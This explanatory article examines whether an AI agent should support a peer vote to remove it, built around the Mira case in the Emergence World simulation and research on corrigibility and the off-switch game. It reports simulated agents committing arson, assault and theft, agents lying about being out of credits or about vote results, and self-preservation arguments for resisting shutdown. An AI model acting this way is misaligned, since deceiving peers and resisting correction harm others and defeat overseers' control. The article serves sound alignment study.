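# When an AI agent endorses its own removal through a group vote

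## What it means for an AI agent to back its own removal

Emergence World is a computer simulation in which AI agents live in a virtual town and govern it by vote, with the power to delete one another. During a run in spring 2026, an agent named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, according to *EMERGENCE WORLD*, an account by Emergence AI, the company behind the simulation.

It is hard to say whether an AI agent should support, oppose, or stay out of a group's decision to remove it, because the group is not the party the agent works for. Researchers have long asked how to build an AI system that lets its developers switch it off, but that work mostly leaves open what an agent should do when other AI agents vote on its removal. Another removal vote followed Mira's. *AI智能體投票「殺死」同類* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, describes a follow-up simulation that September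 in which agents voted to "kill" another agent based on false claims they had not checked.

### Agents, principals and peers

An AI agent of this kind is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads a description of its situation and picks an action, and the program carries it out and includes the result in the next description. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which training has fixed. Agents that run on the same model differ in the material the program supplies.

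*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the research paper on the simulation, describes each resident as a reasoning loop with a role, access to more than 120 tools and three stores of memory: a timestamped log of events, a diary and a record of the agent's relations with every other resident. At the start of each turn, the platform assembles a fresh prompt from all this, adding the agent's name, personality traits, location and current needs. So "Mira" is a name, a job (behaviour analyst) and the contents of those stores. The study ran five parallel worlds, each with its own Mira. Google's Gemini 3 Flash powered Mira in one world and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did in another. Deleting one Mira leaves the others running and the underlying model unchanged.

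An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it should follow, such as the firm that deployed it. A peer agent is another AI agent in the same environment that is not its principal. Peers often have different owners. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules in agent societies, gives the example of a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, where no single party controls all the agents or is trusted by all of them. If the seller's agent votes to expel the buyer's agent, it may be right about the buyer's agent, or it may just be doing its job for the seller.

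Peer agents sometimes claim to speak for a principal, and such claims deserve some suspicion. *Agents of Chaos*, a report on failures of deployed agents, records repeated cases of agents misrepresenting human intent, authority and ownership.

An institution is a body with standing rules and some means of carrying out its decisions, such as a marketplace operator or a town hall. In Emergence World the residents voted, but a separate system-level agent, the Town Hall Administrator, carried out the result. Residents could not see this agent, and it never acted on its own initiative. An institution can also hold authority from the principal, if the principal set it up or agreed to its rules, and then the two become harder to tell apart.

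Mira had no clear principal. Emergence AI came closest, because it wrote the town's founding constitution, including the rule that a proposal needs 70% approval. But nobody was giving Mira tasks. In its prompt, the company instructed every agent to do what the agent believed best for itself, the community, the city and "the universe beyond it".

### Four kinds of removal

How much hangs on a removal vote depends on what "removal" means, and the word covers at least four things.

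The mildest form of removal is a pause. The program stops calling the model and saves the agent's state, and someone can restart it later with only time lost. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, the paper that introduced that term to AI safety research, describe an agent on a single computer that suspends itself to disk and turns off the power. They also point out that this is simple only when the agent has done little in the outside world. If it is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, and restarting the agent might not undo the harm. Taking the structure down first would require parts of the agent to keep running for hours or days.

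Expulsion removes an agent from a group or a task but leaves it running with its memory intact. A buyer's agent expelled from a marketplace can still report to the buyer, and the marketplace can let it back in, though the deal it was negotiating may be gone by then.

In Emergence World, a removal proposal that passed deleted the agent's memory and character. Akkil and colleagues list this among the "irreversible state changes" that residents could bring about by vote. It was irreversible more because of the town's rules than because of the technology. The platform logs every memory write, so the company could presumably rebuild much of a deleted resident, but the other residents had no way to do so. They could vote to create a new agent, though the one time a world approved a newcomer, it never appeared on the roster.

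Finally, a vendor can retire the underlying model. Every agent on that model then stops or moves to a successor. Akkil and colleagues promise to document the closest available replacement if a vendor withdraws a model used in their study. Retirement is reversible only as long as someone keeps a copy of the weights. A town hall of agents cannot order it, because only the company that holds the weights can withdraw them.

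An agent that votes for its own deletion is voting for something that would destroy its character but leave the model intact. This is nearly the opposite of retirement, which withdraws the model but may let the character continue on a new one with its old memories.

### How an agent votes, and what it does afterwards

An agent facing a removal vote chooses how to vote and then, if the motion passes, whether to comply with the result. People can easily confuse these two choices and read a "no" as rebellion or a "yes" as obedience.

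Suppose a clinic's purchasing agent shares an ordering system with the agents of several suppliers, and the suppliers' agents move to expel it for placing duplicate orders. The purchasing agent votes no, explains that a network fault repeated the orders, and alerts the clinic. The motion passes, and the clinic accepts the outcome. The agent hands over its list of open orders and logs out. Its opposition to the removal was consistent with complying with it. An agent could also do the reverse, voting yes to look agreeable and then copying itself to another server before the removal takes effect.

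The responses that matter for the rest of the argument are these:

- Endorse the removal, meaning actively back it, for example by voting for it.
- Comply without endorsing. The agent gives the motion no support but does nothing to obstruct it once it passes.
- Abstain from the vote. This leaves open what the agent will do afterwards.
- Object openly, by voting no, arguing or appealing to the principal, while obeying a valid final decision.
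- Resist covertly, through deception, sabotage or evasion of oversight.

Whether abstaining has a different effect from voting no depends on how the group counts votes. Under Article 1 of the Emergence World constitution, a proposal passes when at least 70% of all agents vote for it. In a town of ten, that means seven votes, so the motion needs six of the other nine agents if the targeted agent votes yes, and seven if it votes no or abstains. Under a simple majority of votes cast, with five others in favour and four against, an abstention lets the motion pass, while a "no" ties it. It was also unclear whether agents in the town could legally abstain, because Article 2 classes silence as a violation of civic duty, while Article 3 says that "silence is permitted".

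An agent can resist covertly through ordinary speech, without escaping and before anyone has voted. In the world that mixed models from several vendors, Akkil and colleagues found an agent announcing that a proposal had passed. The agent had voted on the proposal itself, and the town hall had rejected it 37 hours earlier. A similar lie about a removal vote would belong in the last category.

Residents of Emergence World, however, had almost no choice about whether to comply. The administrator carried out whatever passed, and no tool allowed a resident to alter the world's records. Mira's vote is therefore evidence about endorsement, not about whether Mira would have gone along with a removal it had voted against.

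### Why an agent has a reason to keep running

A well-known argument from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) suggests that agents should normally vote against their own removal. An agent that is off does nothing further towards its goal, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on. His standard example, also used in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, is a chess-playing robot. Once someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so it gives a very low score to any action that allows this. Staying on is a means to more chess, so the robot can prefer it without fearing death or being attached to its own existence. Let V be the score the agent expects if it keeps running, W the score it expects if others remove it, and p the probability of removal. Its expected score is (1 − p)V + pW, which equals V − p(V − W). Whenever V is larger than W, lowering p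 raises the score, whatever the agent's goal is.

The argument no longer applies if W is larger than V, because the agent then has a reason to bring about its own removal. *Basic AI drives*, an entry in LessWrong Wiki, a community encyclopedia on AI and rationality, describes two AIs with the same goals, the less capable of which may conclude that it should destroy itself and leave the other to pursue them. An agent that judged that its presence was damaging its project would be in the same position. A vote for one's own removal is therefore compatible with ordinary goal-seeking, though it requires an unusual estimate of W.

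Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* rejects the argument more broadly. It objects that the argument leans too heavily on an analogy with evolved organisms, and that properly designed AI systems have conditional, externally controlled goals and need not develop ambitions for survival. The first objection seems mistaken, since the chess robot's reasoning makes no use of evolution. The second is closer to Omohundro's view than it looks, because he describes the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". It remains an open question whether anyone knows how to design that counteraction properly.

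In Emergence World, survival was an explicit goal, so the agents did not have to derive it from another one. The prompt put living first in its description of their ultimate goal and included a warning that they would die if their energy reached zero.

### Corrigibility, and the case it leaves out

Corrigibility is the name for the disposition that would counteract the incentive to resist. Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the default incentives to resist. They set at least four conditions:

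1. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least notify the programmers.
4. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

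To make the problem precise, they study a small model with three steps: the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. They then ask what goals would give the agent an incentive to shut down when the programmers press the button, but no incentive to stop them from pressing it, to press it itself, or to cause it to be pressed in some other way.

That last requirement is directly relevant to a vote like Mira's. Soares and colleagues include it because an agent that scores higher when off might deliberately do harm to frighten its programmers into pressing the shutdown button. In the notation above, W larger than V is as much a problem for them as V larger than W, and one family of proposals tries to make the two equal so that the agent is indifferent. An agent that votes for its own removal because it scores removal higher is at least close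 to what they warn against. Voting yes because its principal asked it to is not, but the ballot alone doesn't show which reason the agent had.

Throughout their paper, Soares and colleagues treat "the programmers" as a single party with a single button, and assume that a press of the button is authoritative. They do not consider a shutdown decision by anyone else. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, similarly describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. This narrow scope is reasonable for a toy model, and Soares and colleagues stress that they don't expect anyone to fit literal buttons to real agents. But it means that the definition does not settle what obligations an agent has when its peers vote.

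It is unclear whether corrigibility requires an agent to cooperate when its peers vote to remove it. On a strict reading it does not, because a peer vote is not an intervention by the programmers. The fourth condition might even count against cooperating, since programmers cannot correct an agent that its peers have already deleted. But if the programmers set up the vote and regard its outcome as a correction, then resisting the outcome amounts to resisting them. Emergence AI did write the rule that allowed Mira's town to delete a resident. Even on this second reading, the agent would have to accept the result but would not have to vote for its own removal. Article 2 required every resident to exercise independent judgement when voting, so Mira could have voted no without breaking any rule.

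## The Mira vote in the Emergence World simulation

Mira's vote took place in the only one of Emergence AI's five towns that mixed models. Each town ran for 15 days with ten residents, and the residents' names and jobs, the starting money and the map of more than 40 locations were the same in all five. Four towns each used a single model. In the fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini powered two residents each, and Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash powered three each. Mira ran on Gemini, as did Flora, the town's resource strategist, who became Mira's partner.

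### How the five towns fared

Residents constantly lost energy and had to spend credits on recharging to stay alive. They could earn credits by pitching their achievements to one another and voting on who deserved a grant, or they could steal them. Akkil and colleagues gave every resident working tools for theft, assault and arson, each with a note that using it was a crime, to see who would use them anyway and how the others would respond.

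The towns ended up in very different states. The crime counts below are from Akkil and colleagues, who first published them on the company's blog in May 2026. The voting figures are from *Five Worlds, Five Fates* by Tyl (2026), who builds small agent towns himself and read the figures off the company's charts.

| Town | Residents alive at the end | Crimes | Votes cast | Proposals | Share of votes in favour |
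|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 | 58 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 161 | 26 | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (after about 4 days) | 183 | 35 | 10 | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (within 7 days) | 2 | 0 | 2 | – |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 178 | 59 | 63% |

The Claude town approved almost every proposal. In the mixed town, more than a third of votes were cast against proposals, so reaching 70% approval was not guaranteed.

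A town could have little crime and still do badly. The GPT-5-mini residents broke few rules, but they didn't do what they needed to survive, and all of them died. The Claude residents committed no crimes but told the most lies that Akkil and colleagues could confirm. The researchers checked residents' pleas for help against the credit ledger and found 18 messages in which a Claude resident claimed to be out of credits while still holding some, typically adding that it was about to shut down. Residents of the mixed, Grok and Gemini towns sent a few such messages too. Agents that lie about dying to get credits seem unlikely to vote for their own removal, which is part of why Mira's vote attracted attention.

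Akkil and colleagues attribute 216 of the mixed town's 237 explicit violations (91%) to two residents, Flora and Mira. The paper's figures add up to 114 violations for Flora (77 assaults or threats, 9 thefts and 28 arsons) and 102 for Mira (66 assaults or threats, 11 thefts and 25 arsons). The other eight residents committed the remaining 21.

These totals are uncertain. The blog gives 352 crimes for the same town, rather than 237, and the paper elsewhere lists 56 arsons for Flora, twice as many as in its breakdown by resident. Using the higher arson figure would raise the total only to 265, so it does not explain the gap. But even if other residents committed all 115 missing crimes, Flora and Mira would still account for 61% of the total, so the town had a real grievance against them.

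One of Flora's neighbours, a risk researcher named Kade running on Claude, retaliated. On day 10 in the mixed town, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade had broken no rules in the all-Claude town. Tyl calls the corruption of Claude agents by their neighbours the study's most crucial finding, but it consisted of these three acts, out of 8,168 actions by the two Claude residents. Grok agents changed more, and for the better. Violations fell from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one, although the first figure covers only the four days before everyone died.

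### From a proposal to a deletion

Removing a resident took the same route as any other town business:

1. A resident goes to the town hall, the only place where the tools for proposals and votes work, and submits a title and a description.
2. The Town Hall Administrator checks the proposal for clarity and duplication, then puts it to a vote.
3. Residents vote for or against. The proposer counts as a "yes" without casting a ballot.
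4. The proposal passes automatically once 70% are in favour, and fails once it can no longer get there.
5. The administrator carries out the result.

Step 4 is unclear because Akkil and colleagues describe two different groups of which 70% must agree. The town's founding constitution requires 70% of "all agents". Their description of the platform says the vote takes place "among the eligible present population", which seems to mean the residents at the town hall. If ten residents are alive and four are in the building, the first rule requires seven votes and the second only three.

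Proposals in the Claude town needed six votes besides the proposer's, or seven out of ten, which fits the constitution. "Present" may mean only that residents had to vote at the town hall, or that they had to be alive. Dead residents seem not to have been counted, since the mixed town's survivors apparently kept passing measures when only three were left, and three votes cannot be 70% of ten.

Whichever group the rule counts, its size determines how many votes a removal needs and how many it takes to stop one:

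| Agents counted | "Yes" votes needed | Needed besides the proposer's | "No" votes that block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A resident facing removal can therefore block it alone only if the rule counts three agents or fewer. Seven of the mixed town's ten residents died during the run, but neither the blog post nor the paper says how many were alive when Mira voted, so it is unclear which row applies.

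### What happened to Mira

The published accounts agree on the main events. Mira and Flora had declared each other romantic partners. As the town's government broke down, they set fire to the town hall, the pier and an office tower. A burning building stays closed for four hours, so the town hall fire also shut the only place where anyone could vote. Other residents drafted an "Agent Removal Act". Mira broke off the relationship and voted for its own removal. Its last message to Flora was "See you in the permanent archive". Mira may have been referring to the town's archive, where residents could publish and search records.

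The residents did not strictly need the Act to delete Mira, although the Indian news site ThePrint quotes the Guardian as writing that the deletion was only possible because the other agents had drafted it. In the project's public repository, Akkil and colleagues list a governance vote as one of the two ways a resident can die, the other being loss of energy, and the administrator's standard duties included removing residents. The company had built in the power from the start, and the residents only had to pass a proposal. Whether the company had thereby handed them the decision is a separate question. The residents may not have known that a proposal was enough, since none of the constitution's five founding articles mentions removing anyone, and it would have been natural to assume that the town needed a law first.

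It is also unclear whether the Act named Mira or set up a general procedure that the residents then applied to Mira in a second vote. If the Act was general, Mira could have voted "yes" because it thought the law was good policy, without wanting to be the first resident removed under it. A "yes" to a motion that named Mira would be much clearer evidence that it endorsed its own removal.

On the blog, Akkil and colleagues write that Mira cast "the decisive vote". A proposal passes as soon as it reaches the threshold, so this presumably means that Mira cast the last "yes" vote needed. Even so, a "no" from Mira might not have prevented its removal. Suppose all ten residents were alive and six had already voted "yes". If Mira had voted "no", any of the remaining three could still have supplied the seventh vote. Mira's "no" would have blocked the proposal only if enough of the others had already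 voted against it, or if only three residents were left.

The full record would probably settle most of this. Akkil and colleagues list the raw vote and proposal traces among the materials they release with the paper. In mid-June 2026, however, the project's repository still listed the tool-call data from all five towns as "coming soon", and its listed contents included neither the text of the Act nor a tally of votes. It did link to a replay of each town. The paper doesn't narrate Mira's removal, though its appendix follows three other stories in detail (lawmaking in the Claude town, fighting in the Grok town and Kade's retaliation). The main first-hand account of the removal, which drew more press coverage than any other event in the simulation, is therefore a short paragraph on a company blog.

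### Why Mira voted yes

People have explained Mira's vote in several ways. The company says Mira acted after a breakdown in governance and in Mira's relationship. It quotes Mira's diary, where Mira called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

The Guardian presents Mira's vote as an act of remorse. *The AI Experiment That Ended With Death*, an investor newsletter from Stansberry Research, goes further and presents it as self-punishment, with Mira voting for its own death "for participating in the cruelty". The only published line of the diary contains no apology and does not mention the fires. The company chose that line, a single clause, so remorse may well appear elsewhere in the diary, but nobody has published such a passage. In retelling the line, Tyl renders "act of agency" as "act of free will", which makes it sound more like a human suicide note.

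A hallucinated rule would be more serious, because it would make the vote a mistake. Modernity.news' *AI Bots Placed In Virtual Town For 2 Weeks Go Apesh\*t* (2026), which draws on a report by Britain's Channel 4 News, opens by claiming that Mira voted for its own deletion "after hallucinating an entirely new rule". It later says Mira voted under the Act that the residents drafted. A purely imaginary rule probably couldn't have led to Mira's deletion, since the administrator acts only on proposals that have passed. "Hallucinating" could just be a loose way of saying that the agents created the rule themselves.

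Alternatively, the Act may have been real and Mira wrong about what it required. Mistakes or lies of this kind did occur in the mixed town, where Akkil and colleagues found Flora announcing that "Article 15 is ACTIVE" after the town had rejected it. If Mira believed the law required it to vote for its own removal, its vote would be weak evidence that it wanted to go. Only the text of the proposal and Mira's messages at the time could rule this out.

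The business-technology site Verdict reports that Mira voted to remove its partner, Flora, as well as itself, which most of the other accounts don't mention. If a single motion covered both, Mira couldn't vote to remove Flora without also voting to remove itself, and the "yes" might have been mainly about Flora. If there were two motions, Mira had a separate choice about its own fate and still voted "yes". A joint removal would also make the farewell message easier to understand, because both agents would have been bound for the archive. Stansberry Research counts Flora among the seven dead, which fits a joint removal, but Flora could equally have run out of energy.

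Tyl wrongly places the whole episode in the all-Gemini town. All ten original residents of that town were alive at the end, so nobody can have been voted out there. Verdict places the episode in the mixed town, which is consistent with the deaths.

It seems very likely that Mira voted for its own removal and was removed. The company's explanation of the vote is the best supported, mostly because it is the only one that includes any of Mira's own words. That is still weak evidence, and it would be unwise to rely much on any particular motive.

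### The first of its kind, in a single run

According to Verdict, the company described the vote as the "first recorded instance of an AI agent choosing to self-terminate". Its blog more carefully describes an agent "voluntarily participating in its own termination". The blog's wording is better because other residents drafted the proposal and, unless the town had nearly died out, supplied most of the votes, and the administrator carried out the deletion. A resident who wanted to die alone could have stopped recharging. Even so, an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists self-deletion as a harmful behaviour alongside arson, theft and violence. This treats Mira's vote as further misbehaviour, but the vote could also be read as an offender accepting the town's judgment.

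Mira may well have been the first agent on record to vote for its own deletion, but this is less significant than it seems, since it may be partly because so few agents had been given the chance. Akkil and colleagues compare their platform with two earlier simulations of agent societies, Stanford's Smallville and Altera AI's Project Sid. Both relied on informal norms, and their agents can't have voted for their own deletion if no such vote was held.

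The larger problem is that this is one vote. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but published figures from only one representative run of each. They report that each town's general character stayed the same between runs while the numbers varied, and they make no causal claims about the models. They don't report whether any other run of the mixed town produced a removal vote, or how the target voted if it did. A "yes" in every run would suggest something systematic about the model or the set-up much more strongly than a "yes" in one run out of five.

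The Miras in the other towns offer a rough comparison. In the Grok town, Mira repeatedly said it was dying and begged for a credit while it held about 15. In the all-Gemini town, Mira had the same model, job and founding laws as the Mira that voted for its own removal, and its neighbours committed far more crimes, yet it was still alive on the last day. So neither the character nor the model was enough to produce the vote. The vote may have resulted from the different neighbours or from chance, and one published run per town is not enough to tell which.

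## The case for supporting the group's decision

Whatever led Mira to vote for its own removal, an agent in its position could have good reasons to do so. The main one is that the agent might be faulty, and its peers may be better able to notice than it is.

Language models seem to be bad at spotting their own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which plants errors in models' work, found that models failed to correct errors in their own output even when they had the knowledge to do so. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) suggests that this is partly because of how the text is labelled. Its experiments took a wrong claim from an agent's reasoning about a school maths problem and attributed the same text to a user, a tool or the system's memory. Agents commonly flagged the error when it was attributed to one of these sources, but rarely when it appeared as their own thought. The weakness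 may be smaller than these results suggest, because agents often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake.

An agent's peers have an advantage in noticing its errors, because its output reaches them as outside content. A fault in the agent's goals would presumably be even harder for it to notice than an error in arithmetic, because it would be using those goals to judge itself.

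### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model an agent that takes this possibility seriously. A robot is considering an action that would bring a human some value U, which could be positive or negative. The human knows U and the robot doesn't, but the robot's goal is to get the human as much value as possible. It has three options:

- Act at once, bypassing the human. This yields U.
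- Switch itself off. This yields 0.
- Announce the action and wait. The human either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A rational human allows the action only when it would do some good. Waiting therefore gets the robot the benefit of good actions without the harm of bad ones, and can't be worse than the other two options. Its advantage over the better of them is

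Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

The first term is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Both are positive as long as the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad, so even a fairly confident robot gains by leaving its off switch enabled. If the human presses the switch, the robot learns that the action would have been bad, which it would not learn from a power cut caused by lightning.

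The result holds only if the overseer has reasonably good judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler understands very little.

Deference in the off-switch game also requires the right kind of uncertainty. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction and which is unsure whether opiates or stimulants do this better. It would still resist being turned off, because it does not doubt that it should be drugging people. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programmers' errors in setting up the agent's model of what is valuable can remove its incentive to obey. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds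 that an AI might not value learning, or might not be certain of learning what people actually prefer. The game therefore shows why a well-designed agent would want to defer, but it does not guarantee that real agents will.

### Replacing the overseer with a group

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave adding even a second human to future work, so applying their off-switch game to a vote means extending it. Suppose keeping the agent running is worth +10 to its principal if the agent is sound and −20 if it is faulty, and removing it is worth 0. The agent thinks it is sound with probability 0.7. If it relies on its own judgement and keeps running, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

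Now let a group decide. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out the value of deferring to an overseer who sometimes errs, and their approach carries over directly. If the group reaches the wrong verdict with probability e, a sound agent keeps running with probability 1 − e and a faulty one with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.7(1 − e) × 10 − 0.3e × 20 = 7 − 13e

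This is more than 1 whenever e is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so the group only has to be slightly better than a coin toss.

Most groups won't err equally in both directions, though. If r is the share of sound agents that the group wrongly removes and k is the share of faulty agents that it wrongly keeps, deferring is worth 7 − 7r − 6k. Deferring to a group that always votes for removal (r = 1, k = 0) is worth 0, which is worse than carrying on alone, because the group's verdict contains no information about the agent. But if a group catches every faulty agent, it could wrongly remove four out of five sound ones and deferring would still be worth 1.4, which is better than carrying on alone. Deferring can tolerate so many wrongful removals because a faulty agent causes such a large loss. If that loss were 5 instead of 20, deferring to the same group would be better only if it wrongly removed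 no more than about one sound agent in five.

An "error" here means a verdict that is bad for the principal. If sellers' agents expel a buyer's agent because it bargains too well, that is an error for the buyer, even though it serves the sellers. How often peers err depends partly on their interests and on what they check, and the agent may have only a rough estimate of the rate.

The agent may also know something that its peers don't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant helping someone delete files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. The payoffs are:

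| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always asks first, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So deferring can be a mistake even when the overseer is perfectly rational.

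Garber and colleagues also prove that an agent able to pass on everything it has observed can safely leave the decision to a rational human. An agent should therefore tell the group what it knows before treating the group's verdict as evidence. In the earlier example of the clinic's purchasing agent, the suppliers' agents saw only duplicate orders. Their vote would be much stronger evidence if they still wanted the agent removed after hearing about the network fault.

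### From deferring to voting yes

An agent that lets the group decide makes a weaker commitment than one that votes for its own removal. In the basic off-switch game, the robot never has an incentive to switch itself off. But an agent with a vote can't just wait for the others to decide, because under some rules not voting yes makes its removal harder.

In a town of ten where removal requires seven votes, the target's "yes" changes the outcome only when exactly six of the other nine have voted for removal. If each peer judges correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others, a six-to-three vote raises the probability that the agent is faulty from 0.3 to about 0.84, and keeping it running would be worth about −15 to the principal. The agent should therefore vote yes, even though it would have carried on if nobody had raised the matter. It doesn't need to see the tally, since its vote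 makes no difference in any other case. Voting yes raises the chance of removal from 46% to 73% if the agent is faulty, and from 0.4% to 2.5% if it is sound.

This is probably the best argument for a vote like Mira's, but it depends on the threshold. If five votes out of ten were enough, the target's ballot would decide the outcome only when four of the other nine, a minority, had voted to remove it. The agent would then probably be sound and should vote against removal. The argument also depends on peers judging independently, which they do not do if they share a model or repeat one another's accusations.

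Thorstad (2026) makes a similar argument about requests from humans in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that would otherwise have continued may prefer to stop once someone asks. He compares this to his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. He also does not assume that an agent should never encourage its own shutdown, since doing so might be desirable if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

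### Why a pause is easier to support than deletion

So far, every form of removal has been worth 0. In practice, deleting a sound agent could destroy records its principal needs, while a pause is reversible. Suppose wrongly deleting a sound agent is worth −10 to the principal, and a wrongly paused agent returns after a review and still delivers 8 of the original 10. The other figures stay the same.

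| What happens to a sound agent that the group removes | Worth to the principal | Value of deferring | Deferring beats carrying on if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, with loss of records | −10 | 7 − 20e | e is below 0.30 |
| Removal at no further cost | 0 | 7 − 13e | e is below 0.46 |
| Pause, then reinstatement | +8 | 7 − 7.4e | e is below 0.81 |

An agent should support deletion only if the group is right at least 70% of the time, but it could go along with a pause even if the group were usually wrong. This is mostly because a pause is followed by a review, without which it would amount to removal. A group that always votes for a pause yields 5.6, because every case goes to a reviewer who, in this example, never makes a mistake.

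An agent that can influence the motion should therefore propose a pause and a report to its principal. A pause also preserves the evidence of what went wrong if the agent is faulty. Mira voted for deletion, the form of removal that this reasoning supports least.

### Having more than one party able to stop an agent

In the off-switch game, one human controls the only switch and may fail to use it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) points out that people may have trouble judging whether an AI should be shut down, and may be tempted to keep benefiting from it when they ought to stop it. An agent's peers usually benefit less from it than its principal does, so they should be less tempted to keep it running.

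If the principal would stop a faulty agent 80% of the time, and a second party would do so equally often and independently, the chance that both fail is 4%, compared with 20% for the principal alone. Adding the second party also causes more false alarms. If each party wrongly stops a sound agent 10% of the time, the two together stop 19% of sound agents. That may be acceptable if they can only pause the agent, but the losses would be large if either could delete it.

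This is a good argument for letting several parties pause an agent, but a weaker one for Emergence World's rule, because under a 70% threshold no single resident, however well informed, can stop an agent. The agent's own "yes" makes the safeguard slightly easier to trigger, so an agent with serious doubts about itself has a reason to vote yes. An agent confident that it is sound also has a reason to leave the safeguard working, but it can do that by complying with the result, without voting for its own removal.

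Even humans are far from agreeing on who should have the power to remove an AI agent. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists who should control an off switch for advanced AI as an open question.

### Accepting the rules of a community

A community might also be entitled to an agent's cooperation even if its verdict is wrong. The classic argument for this is in Plato's *Crito*. Socrates is in prison awaiting execution after an unjust conviction, and he refuses his friend Crito's offer to pay for his escape. To explain why, he imagines the Laws of Athens telling him that they brought him into existence and educated him. He lived under them for seventy years when he could have left at any time with all his property, and by staying he agreed to "abide by the sentence of the state". He had the chance to convince the city that it was wrong, and since he failed, he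 has to obey. The Laws also argue that no state could survive if individuals set aside its verdicts whenever they disagreed.

Some of this applies to an agent that has lived in a town, used its services and voted on its laws. If it would have voted to remove any other resident who had set 25 fires, it would struggle to justify voting against its own removal for the same offense.

One objection is that an agent may never have consented. The Laws stress that Socrates made his agreement without compulsion, deception or haste. Mira did not choose to live in the town, had nowhere else to go, and had at most 15 days to think about it. The founding articles did not mention that residents could remove one another. Mira's peers also did not create or educate it, so that part of the Laws' argument would support obeying a developer, not a group of other agents.

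Consent is easier to establish when the principal has given it. A buyer who accepts a marketplace's terms and then sends an agent there has agreed to its rules on expulsion. The buyer, not the agent, owes the marketplace compliance, and the agent should cooperate because the buyer has promised that the agent will.

The *Crito* supports complying with a decision after objecting openly, but it doesn't support voting for one's own removal, even if the agent has consented to the group's authority. Socrates argued his case at his trial, lost, and accepted the sentence without agreeing with it. He also tells Crito to ignore the opinion of the many and listen to the one person who understands a matter, as an athlete listens to a trainer. He evidently did not take the jury's vote as evidence of his guilt. An argument for voting yes has to rest on the agent's doubts about itself, or on its willingness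 to judge itself as it would judge others.

### Agents that want to be shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) go much further and propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Developers would make shutdown hard to reach and offer it as a reward for completing tasks. If they were worried about hacking, for example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens with cryptographic codes. The AI would then have to complete its tasks to gain access. If it learned to hack instead, it would open the safe and shut itself down, and would have no reason to hack anyone else.

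Goldstein and Robinson claim that giving an AI the goal of being shut down has three benefits. Developers can define and reward shutdown much more easily than something like human flourishing. The goal is also less likely to lead to endless precautions. An AI that has made a thousand paperclips can always use more resources to check its count, but an AI that has shut down can't do anything more. Finally, the goal works as a tripwire, because a dangerous new ability leads to shutdown without anyone monitoring for it.

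Conitzer develops a version in which the AI has a secondary goal of being helpful if it cannot shut itself down. He places it inside two nested sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what a program can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak, and the off button lies just outside it. He then sets out what would have to be true for this to keep people safe:

1. Any AI with a dangerous ability would already have more than enough ability to escape the inner sandbox.
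2. Developers try out an AI that can escape but is not yet dangerous before they build anything stronger.
3. That AI immediately escapes and presses the button.
4. The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

He describes these assumptions as "rather strong", and the fourth depends entirely on people.

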